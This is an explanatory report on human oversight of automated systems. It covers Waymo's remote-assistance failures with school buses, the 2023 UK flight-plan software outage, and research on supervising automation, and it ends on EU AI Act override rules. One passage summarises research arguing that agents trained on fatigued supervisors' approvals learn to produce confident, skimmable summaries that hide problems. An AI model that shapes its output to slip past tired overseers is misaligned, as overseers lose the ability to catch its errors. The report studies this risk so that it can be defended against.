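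Waymo could require a second agent to check the answer only for the few questions where a mistake could be deadly, so this would add little work on most days. But the second agent would help little if both agents saw the same blurred or outdated picture.

It is still unknown why the agent answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

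Waymo had an earlier problem with school buses that did not depend on an agent's answer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, nearly two months before the Oltorf Street incident, but the update did not address wrong answers from human agents.

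### Do the cars reject dangerous advice?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the seven companies' replies, found that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

The letters vary more than that. Zoox makes one of the broadest promises, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Motional gives the example that its car will not follow a suggested path if an object is in the way. Tesla's letter describes a "safety envelope" for remote commands, with limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection. These limits would make a bad command less harmful, but they don't amount to a promise that the car will recognise one.

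Waymo says its software can reject any suggestion and is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path. In a video that Waymo cites, the car detects a cyclist about to enter the path an agent has suggested, and waits. But the Austin agent answered a question instead of suggesting a path. The car had sent the question because its software was uncertain, so it was in a poor position to check the answer. The road past the bus may also have looked clear. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus even when they see nobody, because a child may step out from behind it.

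Waymo's narrower claim about unsafe paths may therefore be true, but Austin is a clear counterexample to any general claim that cars reject dangerous advice. Advice is also hard to distinguish from control when the car sends a yes-or-no question and acts on the reply. The agent never touched the steering or the brakes, but the agent's answer apparently determined whether the car moved.

A single case cannot show how often this happens. As with human dispatchers, the car's ability to reject advice offers little protection unless it follows bad advice less often than good advice. Waymo logs every interaction and samples them to check the agents' work, so it could estimate both rates. It could also give cars deliberately wrong answers in simulation. The company says it validates the system in every software release. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme,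 including training, working practices and whether agents were advising instead of driving. These checks are worthwhile, but they don't replace measuring how often cars refuse bad advice.

Markey's office also complains that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial, because cars resolve most of them alone, and says publishing it would help competitors. The first point is fair, but it is an argument for also publishing the number of requests that agents answer. Without these rates, a city cannot work out how close a fleet is to a backlog like San Francisco's.

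The report from Markey's office is less convincing on the Austin agent. The office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A tenth of a second matters a great deal when steering a car remotely, but hardly at all when deciding whether a stationary bus has its lights on. A frozen or badly delayed picture could still have misled the agent, and investigators should be able to check the logs for this.

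### Restrictions and further investigations

By mid-January, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars. It asked the company to stop operating during the morning and afternoon school runs, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This would have limited the cars to hours when the fault could do little harm, even before anyone found its cause. Another Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports.

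On 9 November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 software fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, though citations count only the violations that somebody noticed and reported.

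California's regulators took longer to act on the blackout. In May the Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to passengers, which is much weaker evidence than the proof Koopman wanted. On 14 August the staff approved a large expansion of the service (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. The staff ruled that this was outside their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

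The DMV adopted rules on 28 April that let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, the department barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California. Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets but continued to serve ordinary streets.

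Remote advice could have prevented these incidents only if the cars had requested it. In the recall that followed similar incidents in May, Waymo said its cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or might prioritise avoiding other hazards. A car that doesn't recognise the closure won't request help with it, and Waymo's agents do not watch for trouble unprompted. On Interstate 280, the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo about the car, so several officers blocked its path with their vehicles.

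The freeway ban has no end date. The DMV will review Waymo's corrections once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

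## The 2023 failure of UK flight-plan processing and the return to manual work

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped because it could not process one plan, and staff had to enter flight details by hand. The software had no learned components and did not direct aircraft. But controllers could not safely handle normal traffic without it, so NATS, the company that provides the service, restricted flights for seven hours.

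The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The panel's findings are in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS published its own investigation, which has more technical detail and is less critical of NATS. The two accounts give nearly all the same facts but differ on what the software should have done.

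### What controllers need from a flight plan

Airlines file a plan for nearly every flight, giving the aircraft type, speed and route. The route is a list of airways and waypoints (named positions on the map). Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned.

In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R finds the part of a flight's route that lies in UK airspace and passes it to an older system, NAS. NAS shows each controller the flights that are coming, with their routes, altitudes and expected times. Other tools use the same data to predict conflicts between aircraft. If the data is missing, a controller may get a call from a pilot whose flight details they don't have, and has to enter them while keeping other aircraft apart.

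### Two places called DVL

At 08:32, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that was already in the air and due to enter UK airspace four hours later. The program correctly found the flight's entry and exit points for UK airspace in Eurocontrol's expanded list of waypoints, then looked for the same points in the airline's original list. Airlines don't have to list the exit point, so if it is missing, the program looks for the waypoints beyond it.

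| Waypoint | In the original list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APSOV (UK entry) | Yes | Entry found |
| SITET (UK exit) | No | Try the next waypoint |
| ETRAT | No | Try the next waypoint |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | Only as Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Wrong exit found |

Devil's Lake and Deauville share an abbreviation but are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The program calculated that the flight left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error, disconnected itself from NAS and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

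The failure would not have happened if the program had searched only the part of the route after the UK entry point. It would then have skipped Devil's Lake and matched LGL, the next waypoint on both lists. NATS had put this restriction in its design guide, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left it out of the code. At least six conditions had to coincide for the omission to cause a failure, and FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without this happening.

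### Nearly six hours to a repair

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try to restart the software |
| 09:06 | They call a specialist, who helps remotely |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come to the control centre at Swanwick |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own design expert |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
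| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells staff how to isolate the plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

The restarts failed because a separate message system kept the plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R stopped each time before acknowledging the plan, so the message system sent it again after every reconnection. Staff had created another queue to hold back new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault. Engineers at Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems, worked out what to do within about 20 minutes.

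NATS followed its procedures, but these escalated the problem one level of expertise at a time. At 10:58 managers discussed calling the design expert, but they did not call until 55 minutes later, after the specialist had arrived. Nobody was in charge of the whole incident, and engineers had no single list of suppliers' contacts and support contracts. Near the end, a password problem contributed to a 26-minute delay because the server that engineers had started first did not hold the password database.

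The specialist was at home because NATS bases its engineering rosters on planned maintenance, and it schedules little maintenance on public holidays. That day, 28 August, was both a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for air travel.

NATS argues that restrictions would have been necessary even if the specialist had been on site. That is probably right, but calling the manufacturer sooner could have made them milder. Automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after NATS made that call. At that pace, NATS would have had to call by 09:12 to restore it before restrictions began. If NATS had called at 10:12, when the specialist agreed to travel, processing could have resumed by noon, before the limit fell to 60 flights an hour at 12:30. This estimate is a little optimistic, because the engineers' earlier checks helped the manufacturer rule out other causes.

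### Did all the processing have to stop?

Withholding this plan from controllers was right, because the program had no valid route to show them. NATS also defends stopping work on every other plan. It told the panel that the program could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and that the error kept it from passing the plan to staff. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones amend earlier ones.

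The CAA panel still thought the program should have quarantined the plan by setting it aside and carrying on. NATS found strong evidence for this view in June 2024, when one of its engineers ran the plan through the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R. That version had the same search error, but a separate check caught the nonsensical result, sent the plan to staff and let processing continue. Frequentis Comsoft had dropped the check when it rewrote the code in 2021, and NATS had not known the check existed.

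NATS's worry about a wider fault is reasonable, but the program could count the plans it rejects. If 800 plans arrive in an hour and staff can enter 60 by hand, they can cope with a rejection rate of up to 7.5%. The program could quarantine rejected plans and process the rest while the rate stays below a threshold like this, and stop only when the rate exceeds it, so nobody would have to predict which odd plan will come next.

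More testing is a poor substitute. NATS ran over 400,000 test plans through the 2021 version without triggering the fault. Even if those plans were a random sample, a fault affecting one plan in 133,000 would have about a 5% chance of going undetected. With roughly three million plans a year, such a fault would stop the system 22 or 23 times a year.

### A backup with the same flaw

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against many hardware failures. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. For a plan that always stops this software,

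$$P(\text{backup stops} \mid \text{main system stops}) = 1$$

This was a common-cause failure, and a third identical copy would have stopped too.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft say the backup was mainly meant for hardware and connection failures. To protect against software errors, NATS would need a second program with different code. It has such programs for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but considers them very expensive to develop and test. Neither company knew of any air traffic provider that uses different programs for flight plans. Separate teams writing the two programs can also make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same design guide.

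Keeping the previous version as a backup would be cheaper, and reinstalling an old version restored Australia's electricity dispatch in 2022. The 2018 version of FPRSA-R would not have failed on this plan. However, NATS needed the 2021 rewrite to handle a new way of routing flights in upper airspace, so the old version might have mishandled ordinary flight plans.

Another, much simpler option was not to give the backup a plan that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have kept such a plan from reaching the backup. Staff could then have dealt with one plan by hand while the backup processed the rest.

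### What 60 plans an hour can support

Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. At a combined 60 plans an hour, each terminal handled one every seven minutes. Staff also had to translate the incoming data, which came out of a single printer in a different format. The centre at Prestwick in Scotland had two more terminals, but its staff were qualified only to make minor changes.

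FPRSA-R typically processed 800 plans an hour in busy periods. Once the stored plans are no longer usable, the share of normal traffic that manual work can support is

$$\frac{60}{800} = 7.5\%$$

so NATS has to cut traffic by 92.5%. Its first limit, 360 flights an hour, was about 75% of expected demand, which implies a demand of 480. On that basis, manual entry could support 36 flights an hour. (There are more plans than flights, presumably because airlines file changes.) The strictest limit was close to this figure:

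| In force from | Flights allowed per hour | Cut from 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | 25% |
| 12:30 | 60 | 88% |
| 13:00 | 30 | 94% |

The four hours of flight plans stored in NAS gave staff some time before the full restrictions, but less than four hours. Stored plans go out of date as airlines change routes and times, which they do more during disruption. NATS estimates that staff can keep up with these changes for about two hours, even if NAS holds more data. NATS also has to restrict many flights early because they take off hours before they reach the UK. Some NATS staff had expected restrictions only near the end of the four hours.

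The manual desk, like Waymo's pool of remote assistants, could handle scattered exceptions but not every flight plan at once. After the repair, FPRSA-R processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. At 800 plans an hour, those four hours amounted to 3,200 plans, which would have taken more than 53 hours to process manually.

NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months of the year, to enter 80% as many plans as the software. The extra staff would cost £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented a loss of that size every seven to nine years. But they could not prevent the whole loss, and NATS expects manual entry on this scale to produce an unsafe number of errors. The panel accepted that full manual replacement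 was not justified and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. Quarantining bad plans would probably achieve more for much less money.

### Cancelled flights and stranded passengers

NATS found no flight safety incidents caused by the failure. UK airspace handled 5,592 flights that day, 26% fewer than the forecast 7,536. The hourly limits were much stricter than a 26% cut, but they applied for only part of the day and did not cover flights already in the air or most long-haul arrivals. Staff also exempted 365 flights while the UK-wide limits were in force.

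The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers, according to the CAA. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some could not reach medication packed in their suitcases. Airlines bore about £65 million of the cost, while NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets.

NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but airlines did not reinstate the flights they had cancelled. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. Airlines had made their decisions with little information, since NATS held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure. Some airports learned of the problem from BBC News. Airlines wanted earlier warnings, even about faults that NATS might fix in time, but NATS feared that such warnings would cause more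 disruption than they prevented.

### Changes since, and another failure in 2026

The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about the treatment of passengers. It told NATS to review its fallback arrangements, software testing and use of identical software, and to match engineers' rosters to air traffic levels. It also called for earlier warnings to airlines and regular joint rehearsals. The CAA had not audited the changes to FPRSA-R because it considered them a low safety risk, so the panel asked it to weigh lost airspace capacity as well as safety risk when choosing systems to audit.

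NATS quickly added filters to catch similar plans and installed corrected software on 19 September 2023. It also updated its instructions on the message queues, moved its conference calls to a better platform, and began reviewing when engineers should call suppliers. On 6 September, NATS (2023) said its solution would "avoid any possible recurrence", a claim that applies at most to this particular fault. In 2024 the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure that FPRSA-R could keep running after other kinds of error, which would be more valuable.

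NATS plans to replace both FPRSA-R and NAS in 2030, 15 years later than an earlier target. The panel warned that the staff who know how to maintain the old systems will have retired by then.

Another fault, this one radar-related, disrupted flights for over four hours in July 2025, according to Tabahriti and Plucinska (2026) in *Air traffic control glitch disrupts flights at Heathrow and other UK airports*. On 8 September 2026, a fault in NATS's flight data processing system disrupted close to a thousand flights. NATS announced at 7:34 p.m. that it had resolved the problem, but Heathrow said at 9:19 p.m. that it would take no more arrivals that day, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Air traffic control issue disrupts flights at major UK airports*. Chief executive Martin Rolfe said NATS did not yet know what had gone wrong. In its 2023 investigation, NATS used the term "flight data processing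 system" for NAS, so the 2026 fault may not have been in FPRSA-R.

### What a learned system might do with a strange plan

A learned model might have handled the Los Angeles plan correctly. It could have inferred from the rest of the route that a flight leaving the UK for Paris was far more likely to pass Deauville than Devil's Lake.

With another unusual plan, however, the model might produce a plausible wrong answer instead of an error. Suppose it puts the exit point 40 miles too far east. The flight still enters UK airspace before leaving it, so the check in the 2018 software would not catch the mistake. One controller would receive details of an aircraft that never arrives, while another would hear from an aircraft whose details are not on the screen. No alarm would sound, and a backup running the same model would give the same wrong answer.

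If the model made such a mistake once in 100,000 plans, it would have produced 150 wrong routes from the 15 million plans that FPRSA-R processed. Controllers could probably correct most of them by radio if they were scattered over five years. They would have far more trouble if an airspace change made the model misread hundreds of plans in one morning, because the system would keep running and engineers might not know that anything was wrong.

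Ordinary software could check the model's answer by calculating where the planned route crosses the UK boundary. But if it can do that reliably, NATS has little reason to use a learned model for this task.

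## Experiments on how well people supervise automated control

When the UK's flight-plan software failed in 2023, it stopped, and its engineers knew it had stopped. But if a dispatching system keeps running and issues wrong instructions, a supervisor has to notice the error, trust their own judgement over the system's output, and act in time. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with conventional automation in simulators. Many of their findings are about human attention and skill, so they should also apply to learned systems, though a learned system's errors may be harder to recognise.

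### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. As a result, operators have to handle rare, difficult cases after they have stopped getting practice on routine ones.

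Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner when taking over after something has gone wrong.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process in their heads. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act on very little information.

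Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can detect rare faults for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The paper draws on earlier studies and has no experiment of its own. It warns, among other things, that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by hand, but the next generation will not have. German train dispatching may be approaching this generational change as its experienced staff leave.

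### Performance before and after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. After the program failed, people with low *situation awareness* (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to decide. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. The most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it.

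A later experiment on military flying, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), fits this explanation. When the computer found the target but pilots still controlled the weapon's release, they responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader pattern they found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The lumberjack effect is the idea that more automation improves normal performance but makes a failure worse, just as taller trees fall harder. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes on more of the work or moves from analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

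The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase. A negative correlation means that performance or awareness got worse as automation increased, but for workload it is an improvement, because people reported less of it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
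|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently results moved in one direction, but they don't measure the size of the change. Individual results also vary a lot. For example, two of the eleven experiments on situation awareness found that it improved with more automation.

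The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions, which is the step from advice towards autonomous dispatching. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure apparently comes from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students rather than professional operators.

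### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator. The crews ran nuclear plant procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not worsen their handling of faults, and by one measure it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

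Wickens and colleagues object that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the software supporting the crews kept working. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

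The first objection is sound, but the result still matters for dispatching. If a train breaks down while the dispatching software is working, the software's help may leave people better able to cope. The nuclear study provides little reassurance about cases where the software itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

### Recent air traffic experiments

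Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the automation fail in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

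Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students who had been judging the highlighted aircraft pairs resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose software normally acted for them. The lack of the usual highlight could easily have misled the students who judged pairs, so their faster responses are good evidence that choosing actions keeps people alert.

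The software failed about once every 15 minutes, far more often than a useful automated dispatcher would. By contrast, staff at Australia's electricity market operator reviewed all 376 intervals flagged in 2020 and found no real errors. The experiment probably understates how hard it is to stay alert when failures are rare.

Students missed more of these conflicts when they were tired or when their workload was higher than usual for them, but they resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual. In an earlier study by the same team, rising trust had slowed people down. Students may have reported more trust when the session was going well. A control room shouldn't yet use trust ratings to decide when a supervisor needs help.

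Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested 20 professional controllers and analysed data from 17. In the last eight minutes of a 24-minute session, the software marked some conflicts as handled without resolving them. This fault is particularly serious because marking a conflict as handled gives the controller reason to look elsewhere.

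The study's performance score combines an expert's rating, the controller's own rating, and the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question about how well they were managing the traffic. It does not show how many of these conflicts the controllers caught. Scores tended to be higher when brain-activity measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were more closely linked. Such measures might one day be used to detect when a controller is struggling, but they don't show whether controllers can supervise this software.

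Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage, so there is less to study there so far.

### Missing an error, deferring to it, or acting too late

An override can fail because the supervisor never notices the error, notices it but trusts the machine, or acts too late or wrongly. The chance that it succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{overrule} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{right and in time} \mid \text{overrule})$$

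If these chances are 90%, 60% and 80%, supervisors stop about 43% of errors. A perfect alarm would raise that to 48%, while getting supervisors to overrule 90% of the errors they notice would raise it to 65%.

Waymo suspended its San Francisco service too late to prevent the 2025 backlog. In London in 1992, whoever cleared the exception messages probably made things worse. In 2021, Australian staff accepted three of five wrong results. They may have trusted the prices too much or failed to find the fault in time.

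Experiments often don't show why a person failed to intervene. A student who never resolved a conflict that the software missed may not have seen it, or may have seen it and expected the software to handle it. The first problem calls for a better alarm, and the second for practice at disagreeing with the software.

### A time budget for one override

Suppose software moves an aircraft to a new altitude to avoid one conflict and creates another. The aircraft is now 80 nautical miles from one coming the other way, and each flies at 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they will be within the required 5 miles of each other after

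$$\frac{80 - 5}{16} \approx 4.7 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 281 seconds. The controller needs to restore 1,000 feet of vertical separation before then. The times below are illustrative:

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The controller's scan of the screen reaches the pair | 60 |
| Understand | The controller works out that the new altitude caused the conflict | 45 |
| Decide | The controller chooses an altitude and checks for other traffic | 20 |
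| Act | The controller gives the instruction and the pilot repeats it | 15 |
| Take effect | The aircraft descends 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute | 40 |
| Total | | 180 |

The controller has 101 seconds to spare. If the controller takes three minutes to scan to the pair, the total rises to 300 seconds and the same correct decision comes 19 seconds too late. An alert after ten seconds would cut the total to 130 seconds. Aircraft cannot descend much faster, so detection is the easiest step to shorten.

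Remote operators have to take extra steps before they can intervene. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said an operator first receives, checks and confirms a notification, then connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. One expert said remote operation is worthwhile only if operators do other work while waiting, so they also have to stop that work first. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes a test of one operator handling simultaneous requests from several vehicles, where time lost switching between them also matters.

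Three minutes is a rough figure, and every task has its own steps, but it is useful for comparison:

| Task | Time available | Would three minutes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control of a simulated car | 8 seconds | No |
| The Iberian voltage collapse of 2025 | 24 seconds | No |
| Australian electricity dispatch | 5 minutes until the next instructions | Only partly, since plants follow the wrong ones meanwhile |
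| German train dispatching | Up to 20 minutes ahead | Usually |
| Air traffic forecasts | 20 to 30 minutes ahead | Yes |
| The GridOptions advisory tool | Up to 24 hours ahead | Yes |

The eight-second figure comes from *Highly automated driving*, in which drivers regained control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button, any of which a driver can do without understanding the situation.

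Bainbridge says that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. For failures between these two, thoroughly practised responses can give people more time. This is a sensible rule for dispatching too, except that some operations have no safe shutdown, such as air traffic control, where aircraft have to keep flying while controllers think.

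### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and that people tire of its repeated requests for approval and stop reading closely. Because the agent does most of the work, people also lose the skills they need to judge it.

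The paper adds a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired supervisors approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training rewards the agent for writing them, even if no developer intends it. The next supervisor then finds it even harder to spot a problem.

Conventional dispatch software doesn't have this loop, because nobody trains it on approvals. The loop could arise if a railway trained an assistant on dispatchers' clicks on "accept". A railway could avoid much of the problem by training on what happened to the trains, although those results also depend on which advice the dispatchers followed.

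Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to follow a plan with many steps. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, which they say nobody has yet shown.

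The case for approval fatigue is convincing. The evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities is weaker, because it includes software developers' own reports and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how fast a train dispatcher's skill declines.

### A framework, and its air traffic example

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic that organisations can design effective oversight. They ask whether supervisors have the right information, can detect the warning signs in it, and interpret them correctly. Supervisors also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment.

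In the air traffic example, AI predicts traffic and flight paths. It also predicts collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. A controller can accept a recommendation, change it, replace it, or check with a pilot or colleague. If the risk is severe, the controller can switch off some AI functions and return to manual procedures. Supervisors watch several sectors at once and can also disable a faulty system.

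In a slower layer of oversight, experienced controllers, engineers and developers compare errors across sectors and replay incidents. Suppose that after a software update, the AI makes the same mistake twice a day in each of 20 sectors. Each controller sees two odd recommendations a day and overrides them, while the engineers see all 40 and can look for a common cause. A third layer checks compliance with regulations.

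In the example, controllers may also be too busy to oversee the AI, and it may be unclear whether a controller or a supervisor should step in. Gaube and colleagues used the example to try out a planning template and did not measure whether real controllers catch more errors. Even if a manager completes the whole template, a controller could still take three minutes to notice a conflict.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

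One way to reduce over-reliance on automation is to make supervisors record their own decision before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see a recommendation first tend to agree with it, and EU law expects supervisors to guard against over-reliance. But users may dislike systems that reduce it, and the extra work can hurt performance. In a 1980 experiment that Bainbridge cites, computer help made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

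A control room could limit the time spent on independent decisions by asking for them only occasionally. If a train dispatcher handles 200 recommendations in a shift and decides one in 20 of these cases without the software, at 90 seconds each, this takes 15 minutes. Comparing those decisions with the software's recommendations would also measure how often the two agree independently, which the acceptance rate does not.

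Planting errors is another way to test supervision, because real errors are too rare to show reliably how often staff catch them. The Australian staff rejected two of five real errors, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. If staff caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 36% and 81%. Collecting 20 real errors at the rate of 2020 and 2021 would take about eight years.

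Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting it. Errors planted to test supervisors carry the same risk if supervisors cannot tell how reliable the real system is. Managers could reduce this risk by revealing each planted error soon afterwards. They must also make sure that no planted error reaches a real train or aircraft. The results will probably overstate how well supervisors normally catch errors, since people look harder when errors are more common. Supervisors may also reject good decisions to be safe if managers use the scores to punish them.

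Regular manual operation addresses the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The London Ambulance Service's return to a partly manual system in 1992 went fairly well because staff had worked that way days earlier, though this is one case, not a test. A railway would naturally schedule manual sessions for quiet hours, when mistakes do little harm, so its dispatchers would need simulators to get practice with crowded lines. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of working out what is wrong.

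There is little evidence that displays showing what the machine intends to do help people supervise it. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the effects of automation, though it had too few studies to rule this out. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* examined workload, acceptance and willingness to use such a system among 11 experts and 10 students, but controllers may accept an explanation even when it is wrong.

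Showing controllers the software's planned actions isn't enough, because in the malfunction that Borghini and colleagues studied, the software marked conflicts as handled when they were not. Some software developers treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A better display would compare the plan with independent measurements and, for example, warn the controller if radar shows that an aircraft has not changed altitude as planned.

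Supervisors can also do better if the software leaves the right decisions to them. Emergency medical dispatchers interviewed for *Stewarding scarce response capacity* valued automatic dispatch for its speed, but wanted a person to listen to some calls first, such as those involving suicide or assault. When one dispatcher was busy with an urgent task, colleagues watched the queue and answered the radio. The interviews don't measure whether this saved lives, but routing suicide, assault and similar calls to a person would let dispatchers judge them before an ambulance leaves, so they wouldn't need to override the software.

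## What laws and official guidance require of human override

Experiments suggest that supervisors catch only some of an automated system's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 will nevertheless require that people be able to understand, override and stop AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Not every dispatching system is in that class.

### Which dispatching systems are high-risk

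Ambulance dispatch is the simplest case, because Annex III of the Act lists AI that dispatches emergency services or prioritizes calls as high-risk. The London software of 1992 did this job, but the Act's definition of AI excludes it because it followed rules written by people.

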